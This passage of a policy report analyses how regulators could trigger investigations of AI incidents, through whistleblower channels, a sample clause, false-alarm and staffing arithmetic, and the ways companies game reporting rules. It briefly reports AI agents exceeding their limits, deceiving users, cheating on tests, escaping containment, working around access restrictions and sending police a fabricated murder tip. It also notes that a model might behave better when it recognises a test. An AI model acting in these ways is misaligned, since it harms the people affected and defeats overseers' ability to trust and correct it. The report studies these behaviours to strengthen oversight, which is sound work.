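| Deadline | 45 days to decide, then 60 for the agency's report | Normally 5 working days to begin inspecting a serious hazard | Goal of 180 days to resolve |
| Who investigates | The agency concerned | OSHA inspectors; the employer in lesser cases | NRC staff, sometimes using information from the company |
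| Received | 2,535 in fiscal 2025 | 30,887 answered in fiscal 2025 | 261 in 2024 |
| Referred or inspected | 23 referrals | 6,664 inspections | A review board chooses the response |
| Substantiated | 30 of 47 recorded outcomes | Serious violations at half the sites inspected after complaints, in a 2004 review | 18% of reactor concerns and 39% of materials concerns, with some still open |

The OSHA figure in the last row comes from *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The percentages are not directly comparable because each agency filters out a different share of allegations before anyone investigates. The Office of Special Counsel's high rate probably reflects how few allegations it lets through, and does not show that the other 99% were false.

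Securities regulators do not promise to investigate the tips they receive. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, according to a summary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, and it decides which ones to pursue. To encourage good tips, it offers people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Such rewards would work less well for AI safety, because many of the failures an engineer might notice break no law and so would not lead to a fine.

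### Where current AI law stops

AI law protects some of the people who speak up, but it does not oblige a public body to investigate what they reveal.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the statute. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's investigation. But the attorney general has no duty to investigate.

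In November 2025 the European Commission opened a channel for anonymous reports of suspected AI Act breaches to the AI Office. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. The directive also requires national authorities to follow up diligently and normally to give feedback within three months. However, those duties fall on member states, not on the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. European protection against dismissal may also do little for an engineer in San Francisco with an American employment contract.

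Members of both parties introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It had not become law by June 2026 and will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan included its text in a wider discussion draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would protect employees and independent contractors from retaliation if they report an "AI violation", meaning a breach of federal law or regulations related to AI.

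How much that covers depends on how many federal AI rules exist. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would create some, including a duty to report any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". An employee who revealed that a company had hidden such a failure would be reporting a violation. The government could then request an extra audit but would not have to, so an employee who lost their job could win it back without anyone finding out whether the model was safe.

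### What followed when AI staff spoke up

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, told the company in December 2023 that its image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board to ask for an independent review. Microsoft blocked some of the prompts that produced such pictures within days, but the commission confirmed only that it had received his letter.

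OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says one reason was a memo he had shared with the board, warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI says raising these concerns did not lead to his dismissal. That July, The New York Times reported that a hacker had accessed OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023. Executives had told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they did not consider the breach a threat to national security. They may have been right, but nobody outside the company could check their judgment.

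Also in July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements illegally discouraged employees from talking to regulators. OpenAI had already dropped terms under which departing employees could have lost their shares for criticising the company. The SEC does not normally reveal whether it is investigating, so people who complain to it may wait years without knowing whether anyone has acted.

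A leaked document produced a faster response. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages, and Senator Hawley announced an investigation the next day. Nobody had to assess the source's credibility, because Meta could not plausibly deny its own document. But few employees can safely take documents, and a rule that required documents would exclude many honest witnesses.

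Some warnings contain nothing to investigate. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and warned in a public letter that the world was in peril. He also wrote about how hard it was to let one's values govern one's actions, but he did not allege a specific safety failure. An investigator could not have opened a case on the letter alone, but could reasonably have invited Sharma to say more.

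### A sample clause

The clause below uses OSHA's "reasonable grounds" standard because few employees could show a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing without access to records outside their own team. "The investigator" is again an independent public body.

1. Any current or former employee, contractor or adviser of a developer may allege to the investigator that the company:
   - hid an incident, or a model's crossing of a threshold, from people entitled to know;
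   - left out, cut short or misreported a safety test or safeguard that its published framework required; or
   - knew that a model was escaping its limits and failed to contain it.
2. The investigator must interview the person within seven days if they can be reached, and decide within 30 days whether there are reasonable grounds for the allegation. There are reasonable grounds if it describes a specific event or decision, rests on documents or on what the person saw or heard directly, and is not clearly contradicted by evidence the investigator already has. The person's motive is irrelevant.
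3. The investigator may order the company to preserve records at once. The order should cover enough other material to avoid revealing who spoke.
4. If there are reasonable grounds, the investigator must open a first inquiry and finish it within 60 days. Asking the company for its account is not enough. If the inquiry finds reason to believe that the allegation is true and serious, a full investigation must follow.
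5. To refuse an inquiry, a named official must give the person written reasons within the 30 days. The person may ask an official who took no part in the decision to review it. If the investigator misses the deadline, the first inquiry opens.
6. The investigator must review together any three refused allegations about the same company within 12 months. It must publish yearly counts of allegations received, refused, investigated and substantiated, and an outside auditor must check a sample of the refusals.
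7. No contract may prevent a person from using this clause, and no company may punish them for it. Someone who knowingly lies loses this protection.

The fifth paragraph makes the first inquiry a rebuttable default. If the investigator had too few staff to assess the allegations, inquiries would open anyway, and the allegations would not sit in a backlog. This would be unworkable for an agency with the SEC's 27,000 tips, but a channel for the staff of a few AI companies should receive far fewer tips.

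Protecting the person's identity may be harder than the clause suggests. If only four people knew about a failed test, the company would know from the investigator's first question about it that one of them had spoken. The investigator could ask about several tests at once, but a determined manager might still guess.

### Applying the clause to the launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, employees told The Washington Post that the company had pressed its safety staff to rush through tests for catastrophic risks in order to meet the launch date. They said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. A member of the team responsible for the tests said the team had squeezed them into a week but had completed them. OpenAI acknowledged the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. Five senators wrote to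 the company with questions, but no law required anyone outside OpenAI to examine the test records.

A tester who contacted the investigator could have described the schedule and the pressure from direct experience, which would have satisfied most of the second paragraph. It is less clear whether the allegation fitted the first paragraph. If the clause covered only omitted tests, the investigator would have had to refuse to investigate, because the team had finished its work. The words "cut short" allow an inquiry, but only if the tester could identify something specific that the team had planned and then dropped or shortened.

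Investigators would have compared the original test plan with the testing done and read the messages about the launch date. They might well have cleared OpenAI, which would also have been useful, because Adam Raine's parents later alleged in their lawsuit that the company had compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. But the disputed tests concerned dangers such as weapons and hacking, so even a thorough inquiry in 2024 might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would respond to a suicidal teenager.

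The clause would not have delayed the launch either. If a tester had come forward on 1 May, the investigator could have taken until 31 May to decide and until the end of July to finish the first inquiry. Only a safety review that had to finish before release could have held GPT-4o back.

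## Estimating false alarms and the number of investigations

Fairly weak evidence is enough to trigger a first inquiry under the sample clauses for deaths and insider allegations, so a legislature will want to know how many inquiries to expect and how many will be false alarms. A false alarm is an event that meets the trigger even though the model played no material part in it or investigators can learn little from it. Nobody has the data for a precise forecast, but simple arithmetic can rule out some bad triggers and show which unknown numbers matter most.

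### Deaths that would happen anyway

OpenAI says that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users die at the same rate, the expected number of suicides among them is:

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year

That is about 300 a day, even if the product has no effect on anyone.

The suicide rate is the more certain of the two inputs. According to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), the World Health Organization (WHO) put it at 8.9 per 100,000 in 2021. *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* estimated 9.0, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 9.6. Both figures depend partly on modelling. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* explains that 97 of the 183 countries it covers lack death records good enough to use directly,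 and that officials often record suicides as accidents or deaths of undetermined intent.

The number of users is less certain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that OpenAI's method can count the same person more than once, for example if they have two accounts. If there were 1 billion users instead of 1.2 billion, the estimate would be 90,000 deaths. Users may also differ from the world population in age, sex and country. Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) gives regional suicide rates from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa. At those rates, the total for 1.2 billion users would be between 48,000 and 138,000 deaths.

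Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has done a similar calculation. According to Marketing Magazine's *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?*, he started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, assumed that about 10% of them had talked to ChatGPT, and arrived at 1,500 a week, or 78,000 a year. A psychologist quoted in the article objected that people were using his figure to confuse coincidence with causation. She was right, but a drafter needs to know the number of coincidences to estimate false alarms.

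A trigger that covered every user's suicide would therefore produce about 75 cases for every report the NTSB completed in 2025. If each case took three investigators a month, the work would require 27,000 full-time investigators. A trigger that covered every user's death would produce far more cases, since suicide accounts for only about 1.1% of deaths worldwide.

The total also can't show whether ChatGPT is dangerous. If it raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 1,080 more people would die each year. But uncertainty about the global suicide rate alone changes the expected total by more than 15,000, which would hide those extra deaths or the same number of lives saved. Finding out what the model did requires looking at individual conversations or carefully comparing groups of users.

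### Adding a screen

The sample clause on deaths requires a further sign, such as talk of suicide in the conversations. Suppose 1,080 deaths a year meet this condition, and the model was materially involved in 100 of them. These figures and the error rates below are invented, because nobody has published real ones.

Investigators make a first inquiry into each of the 1,080 deaths. Suppose they refer 90% of the 100 real cases for full investigation, and wrongly refer 5% of the other 980 deaths. That makes 139 full investigations, of which 90 (about 65%) are real cases and 49 are false alarms. The first inquiries miss the other 10 real cases.

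The general formula is:

share of full investigations that are real = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

p is the share of deaths in which the model was materially involved, s is the share of those deaths that the first inquiry sends on, and f is the share of the other deaths that it wrongly sends on. In the table, only one input changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Full investigations | Real cases among them | Share real | Real cases missed |
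|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 139 | 90 | 65% | 10 |
| The model was involved in 20 deaths, not 100 | 71 | 18 | 25% | 2 |
| The inquiry catches 60% of real cases, not 90% | 109 | 60 | 55% | 40 |
| The inquiry wrongly sends on 20% of the others, not 5% | 286 | 90 | 31% | 10 |
| 10,800 deaths meet the condition, with the same 100 real cases | 625 | 90 | 14% | 10 |
| All 108,000 suicides qualify, with the same 100 real cases | 5,485 | 90 | 1.6% | 10 |

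When real cases are rare, even a small error rate among the others produces most of the full investigations. If every user's suicide qualified for an inquiry, and the inquiry correctly cleared 95% of innocent cases, more than 98% of the resulting full investigations would be false alarms.

The share of real cases is also a poor measure of an agency's performance. An agency could raise it by sending on only the most obvious cases, and nobody would see the real ones it had rejected.

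The row with 10,800 deaths may be closer to the truth than the original example. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If people who died by suicide were no more likely than other users to show such signs, about 160 of the 108,000 would have done so in a given week. They are surely much more likely to show them, and the sample clause covers 12 months of conversations, so several thousand qualifying deaths would not be surprising. These figures are worldwide, so one country's investigator would receive only that country's share, and only the deaths that somebody reported.

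A first inquiry that relied on a company's automated flags would probably miss more than one that read the conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had sometimes produced content it should have blocked, usually because its classifier (a program that sorts messages by risk) had underestimated how serious the conversation was.

### When a case is worth investigating

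An investigation is worth opening if its expected benefit is greater than its cost. If C is the cost of an investigation, B is the benefit of investigating a case that matters, and p is the probability that this case matters, the expected benefit is p × B. The decision rule is therefore to investigate when:

p > C ÷ B

Suppose a full investigation costs $300,000, including the company's time and the computing needed to rerun the model, and investigating a real case prevents $3 million in harm. A full investigation is then worth its cost only if the chance that the case is real is at least 10%. Of the 1,080 deaths in the example, 9.3% are real cases, so fully investigating every death would cost $324 million and prevent $300 million in harm.

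The first inquiry changes the result because cases that pass it have a 65% chance of being real, well above the threshold, while those that fail have a chance of about 1%. Fully investigating the 139 cases that pass would cost about $42 million and yield $270 million in benefits. Even if each of the 1,080 first inquiries cost $10,000, the net benefit would be more than $217 million.

A legislature can apply this rule to categories of event when it writes the law. If most cases in a category meet the threshold, investigation can be automatic. If officials instead estimated the probability for each case, they would exercise the discretion that a trigger is meant to limit.

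The benefit, B, is much harder to estimate than the cost. It depends on whether investigators discover something the company did not already know, whether the company or a regulator acts on it, and how much harm would otherwise have followed, which no one can observe. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, the $3 million in the example amounts to a guess that an investigation has a 30% chance of preventing one.

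B also changes from case to case. The first investigation of a flaw may lead to a repair for every user, while the fiftieth will probably add little. Some apparent false alarms are useful too, because clearing a model can stop a company from repairing the wrong thing. Companies may also take more care if they expect an investigation, but this benefit comes from the rule as a whole, not from any single case.

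For an event that might foreshadow a catastrophe, B could be enormous. If B were $1 billion, a $300,000 investigation would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.03%. This is a good argument for investigating an agent that escapes into another company's systems, even if it causes little damage. But the same argument can justify investigating almost anything if someone imagines a large enough disaster, so a drafter should apply it only to a short list of events with a plausible route to catastrophe.

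Because investigators are scarce, an investigation can also take them away from other safety work, a loss that its budget doesn't include. For example, METR announced in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. If an incident inquiry had taken them away, they would have found fewer weaknesses.

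### How many events without deaths

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the best-known count of misbehaving agents, lists 44 incidents. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that reported them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 of the incidents the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

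The 44 incidents do not give an annual rate. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed four companies over one month, but the public documents do not cover the same month. METR also judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, and included only the most interesting. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from OpenAI. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how badly its models behave. METR could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or not disclosed.

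The 44 incidents are therefore best used as a minimum. If each had required a first inquiry of 10 working days by one person, and the five most deceptive had then required three people for another month, the total would have been about 740 working days, or a year's work for three to four investigators. An agency could easily handle that, but the number of incidents a reporting duty would reveal is uncertain.

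Public databases suggest that the number of reported AI incidents is growing. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, in late 2018. Entry 672 covers Israeli military targeting software that became news in April 2024. Entry 1375, which had been added by April 2026, covers OpenAI's failure to alert the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If the numbers roughly follow the order in which editors added the entries, the database took more than five years to reach entry 672 and about two more to double that number, adding about 350 entries a year.

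But the number of incidents in these databases depends on publicity as well as harm. More journalists now write about AI, and editors can add old events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news stories, and its errors can be large. According to the summary in OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), the escapes led to cybersecurity breaches. Yet the monitor classified the article as a "hazard", on the ground that it described no actual harm.

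The databases also omit most of what companies know. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the founder explains that many companies fear lawsuits, so they keep complaints and bug reports instead of detailed accounts of harm. Some of those complaints and bug reports could become incident reports if the law required it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also finds that existing reporting relies largely on public information.

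Near misses could add far more cases. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If that ratio held for AI agents, 20 harmful incidents a year would come with as many as 6,000 near misses. It may not hold, since hospitals and coding agents fail in different ways. Still, a drafter who wants to investigate near misses should plan for thousands of reports and define narrowly which ones trigger an inquiry.

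### Eight criteria tested on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, developed criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tested them against regulation as it stood in April 2026. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
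3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even if no harm has occurred.
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and was the harm severe or catastrophic?
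6. Would containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Has irreversible damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Five of the ten test incidents qualified for escalation, two qualified for an alert and three were discarded. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents to cover different risks and expose weaknesses, so the proportions don't show how often real events would qualify. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some incidents differently.

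Screening for causation first keeps the number of cases down, but it is a poor way to trigger investigations. The criteria excluded OpenAI's failure to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter because the AI system might have detected the danger but was judged not to have caused it. They also excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Neither case may have needed an international response, but an investigator might reasonably examine what the company did in the first and what, if anything, the model contributed in the second.

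The third criterion transfers better. It covers a few rare, serious events, so it should create little work, and it applies even if no one has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues modelled it on international health rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox.

The fourth criterion helps with harms that look minor individually. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Few of those images would have justified an investigation on their own, but together they reached the severity the criteria required.

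Some harms never form a distinct event. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that around 500,000 users a week showed signs of serious psychological distress. A trigger that required only that such users exist would be met every week. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal level and investigating when the number rises abnormally, as banks do with losses from fraud.

In the screening example, 1,080 qualifying deaths a year average 90 a month, and chance alone would very rarely produce a month with 120. A jump to 120 soon after a company changed its model would be a good reason to investigate the change, even if no single death looked unusual. But this method could not detect a harm that was already part of the normal level. Gomez and colleagues also warn that too few incidents have been recorded to set reliable levels yet, and that the companies hold most of the data.

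### Keeping the workload manageable

To estimate staffing, suppose again that a first inquiry takes 10 working days and a full investigation takes 60 (three people for about a month). The 1,080 first inquiries and 139 full investigations would need about 87 investigators, each working 220 days a year. With 10,800 qualifying deaths, the agency would need more than 660 investigators, about 1.6 times the NTSB's total staff.

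An agency that staffed only for the average would also build up a backlog, even if its annual forecast were exactly right. An average of 139 full investigations a year is between 11 and 12 a month, but by chance alone, about one month in twenty would have 18 or more.

Shortening the first inquiry saves the most in this example, because first inquiries take up more than half of the work. If investigators could finish one in four days, the agency would need 58 people instead of 87. English maternity investigators can drop some cases early because of a brain scan, and investigators of AI incidents could do the same with a few fixed questions about the conversations and the company's warnings. But hurried staff could miss more real cases. In the table, lowering the catch rate from 90% to 60% quadruples the number missed.

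Varying the depth of full investigations also helps, as it does for the NTSB and American nuclear regulators. For incidents in which developers lose control of a model, the Institute for Security and Technology, which published *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, has proposed warning levels that run from normal operation to a fundamental failure of control. A law could set a minimum response for each level, such as a records review at a low level and a full team at the highest. Without a minimum, an overworked agency could assign almost everything to the lowest level.

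Grouping is appropriate for cases that involve the same model and the same apparent flaw. Courts already do something similar. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* says that a court coordinated mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. If 40 deaths followed similar conversations with one version of a model, investigators could examine five in depth and check whether the other 35 fitted the same explanation. They would have to be willing to split the group, because similar replies may have different causes, and each family will still want to know what happened to their relative.

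A rebuttable default saves time when a case is plainly a false alarm, for example if a death turns out to have been natural, but not when officials can't tell. Officials under pressure may also refuse cases that should be investigated, since a tired official can sign 50 similar refusals in an afternoon. The outside audit of refusals in the sample clause on insider allegations would therefore be useful here too.

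All these measures risk discarding cases that mattered. An agency will not learn how often this happens unless it checks, which it can do by investigating a random sample of the events it would otherwise have ignored, much as the health department's watchdog did for American hospitals.

The sample has to be fairly large. In the screening example, the first inquiry rejects 941 deaths, 10 of which are real cases. If investigators re-examined 100 of the 941 at random, they would have about a one in three chance of finding none of the 10. Finding none would still be consistent with as many as 26 missed cases. With a sample of 300, the chance of finding none would fall to about 2%, but the checks, at 10 working days each, would occupy nearly 14 people for a year. An agency could spread the checks over several years, or sample more heavily from the cases it had found hardest to reject.

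Sampling also means reading private conversations that gave no cause for suspicion, so for deaths I would limit it to cases already reported to the investigator. Sampling raises fewer objections for agents in training, whose records mostly concern the company's own tests.

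## How trigger definitions are gamed, and what limits it

Any forecast of how many investigations a trigger will produce assumes that companies report the events that meet it. But a company that wants to avoid an investigation has several ways to keep an event outside the definition. Outsiders cannot easily tell deliberate evasion from error or neglect, but largely the same safeguards work against all three.

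| Way around the trigger | How it shows in data | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassify the event | Independent records contain more events than the company's reports | Define events by observable facts, and count allegations |
| Avoid learning of it | Outsiders find events before the company does | Require monitoring and searches of logs |
| Delay its "discovery" | Long gaps between event and report, or many old events reported together | Record both dates, and treat information from any source as notice |
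| Weaken the test | Results cluster just below the threshold, and repeat tests give higher ones | Set minimum standards for tests, and repeat some of them |
| Rewrite the threshold | The wording changes shortly before a result | Apply the old wording to models already in testing |
| Move the activity | Activity grows just outside the definition | Add a catch-all clause, and let officials widen the definition |

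### Evasion in other industries

American employers must record a work injury if it needs more than first aid. Stitches count as medical treatment but adhesive strips count as first aid, so how a cut is closed can determine whether it is recorded. In a GAO survey for a 2009 report, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said they had been pressured to undertreat injuries so that employers would not have to record them.

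Rosenman and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, matched official records in Michigan with other sources, such as workers' compensation claims. They estimated that the national system missed 61% of work-related injuries and illnesses, or up to 68% after allowing for cases that no source had recorded. Some cases are missed without any intent to hide them, since an illness may appear years after the exposure that caused it. American hospitals' records of patient harm have a similar gap.

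Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and fully control pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model that recognises a safety test could similarly behave better during the test than in ordinary use, even if nobody programmed it to.

Manipulated measurements often cluster just below a limit. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) studied ten years of daily pollution data from 113 Chinese cities, where officials gained credit for each "blue-sky day" with an index of 100 or less. About half of the cities reported suspiciously few days just above 100 compared with just below it. Detecting manipulation from such gaps takes thousands of results, more than a handful of frontier developers will produce, so a regulator would have to repeat some of their tests instead.

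*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' pollution reports with repeat measurements at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 7% of plants exceeded a limit on particle pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much the rechecking achieved by itself.

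A company can also move an activity somewhere the rule does not apply. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state permit that would have required it to report collisions. It argued that the cars were not legally autonomous because a person had to monitor them. California revoked the cars' registrations. Uber then moved them to Arizona, which had no such reporting rule, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian there in 2018.

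Activity can also shift to times when no one is measuring. Many American air monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a published schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) found from satellite data that particle pollution was about 1.6% higher on days without readings. A developer that monitored its agents only during formal evaluations would leave a similar gap.

If a trigger relies on a company's own policy, the company can change what sets it off by rewriting the policy. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed the security standard it was about to apply to that model so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The change may have been sensible, but a trigger for breaches of the standard would have covered fewer cases as a result. Triggers based on developers' own thresholds for dangerous capabilities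 have the same weakness.

### The Standing General Order on automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had to stop companies from avoiding crash reports when a driving system handed back control just before impact. A rule that covered only crashes in which the system was on at impact would have allowed this. In 2022 NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, the Autopilot system had given up control less than a second before impact. This does not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to avoid reports, but a rule limited to systems that were on at impact would have rewarded it for doing so.

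NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the 30 seconds allow for the handover and for confusion about who is driving. Tesla's safety statistics use a five-second window, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. If the driver took control 20 seconds before a crash, it could be reportable to NHTSA but absent from Tesla's figures.

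Two other definitions leave little room for argument. An event counts as a "crash" even if the vehicle touched nothing, as long as it allegedly contributed to another vehicle's collision, for example by braking suddenly. A company has "notice" once it receives information about a crash from any source, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts.

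The order applies to 106 named companies. They must report a crash within five days of notice if it:

- killed someone or sent someone to hospital;
- involved a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- set off an air bag; or
- left a vehicle needing a tow, if the car had an automated driving system.

An automated driving system can do all the driving in at least some conditions. "Level 2" systems such as Autopilot steer and control speed, but the driver must supervise them throughout. Companies also file monthly reports of less serious crashes involving automated driving systems. These include crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage, and crashes that caused less if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

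The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and loosened several requirements. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), this forced them to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed, and added the $1,000 threshold for automated driving.

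These changes are reasonable responses to a heavy workload. It is harder to defend the decision to stop requiring companies to file a monthly report confirming that they had nothing to report. A company can now hide a crash by staying silent, whereas before it would have had to make a false statement in that report.

The broader duties for automated driving systems also give companies a reason to label a system Level 2. NHTSA notes on its data page that companies have misclassified systems in both directions, which suggests confusion more than strategy.

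The order only requires reporting, so NHTSA still chooses which crashes to investigate. It expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year and estimates that three-quarters of them will take 15 minutes each to review. In May 2026 it declined to require reports of near misses or independent verification of reports. It argued that verification would delay information it needed while the evidence was fresh, and that it already compares reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

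### Late and incomplete crash reports

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla on 19 August 2025, stating that the company had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, many of them in a single batch (NHTSA, 2025). Most of the reports were about crashes that the order then required companies to report within one or five days of receiving notice. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

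That October, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed more than 110 reports and asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash. It also requested a history of system outages and asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and was covered in the press. Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025, but NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

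Even if Tesla's explanation is true, the case exposes a weakness in any deadline that starts with notice. A company with faulty data collection learns of crashes later, so it gets more time. The order's treatment of press reports limits this. Once a company has seen a newspaper story describing a crash, it can't claim that it is still waiting for data from the car.

A company can also report an event and reveal almost nothing about it. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating in its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla redacts the account in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Lambert has identified some crashes by matching the remaining details, such as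 city, time and model, with local news. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 Tesla crashes with driver assistance in July 2026, including four fatal ones that the public had not linked to it. Tesla files about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, but Lambert acknowledges that its customers probably also drive the most miles with such systems.

The clearest case of concealment under the order involved Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 fine in a separate criminal case. The order made Cruise report the crash, but officials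 needed other evidence to learn about the dragging.

### When the clock starts

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the suspect's description, though the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

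Anthropic disclosed the event on 9 October, 83 days later. Officials criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw or worked around access restrictions, and states that the known cases had minimal impact. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved. This does not show that Anthropic was trying to evade a rule, and the tip would probably not have met the definition of a critical safety incident.

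But if it had, California's 15-day limit, counted from the event, would have expired on 2 August. Counted from discovery, the same limit could have been met even though the police waited two months. The deadlines in the two federal bills also run from discovery. Such deadlines penalise a company for hiding what it knows, but not for being slow to find out.

A law can't require a company to report an event it doesn't know about, but it can require every report to give the dates the event occurred and was discovered, with a written explanation if they are more than, say, 14 days apart. Repeated long gaps could then trigger an inquiry into the company's monitoring, even if each event was minor. Regulators also need to watch for delay after discovery. General Motors paid a $35 million penalty in 2014 for reporting a faulty ignition switch late. It should have told NHTSA within five working days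 of determining that a safety defect existed, but information about the fault had circulated inside the company for years.

### Does a reporting duty reward ignorance?

Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessments reveal, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly. Similarly, American home sellers must disclose any lead paint they know about but do not have to test for it, so a seller who never tests has nothing to disclose.

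A simple model shows when the incentive matters. Let V be a test's value to the company, C its cost, R the cost of the report and investigation that a bad result would bring, and p the chance of a bad result. The company gains from an optional test only if:

V > C + pR

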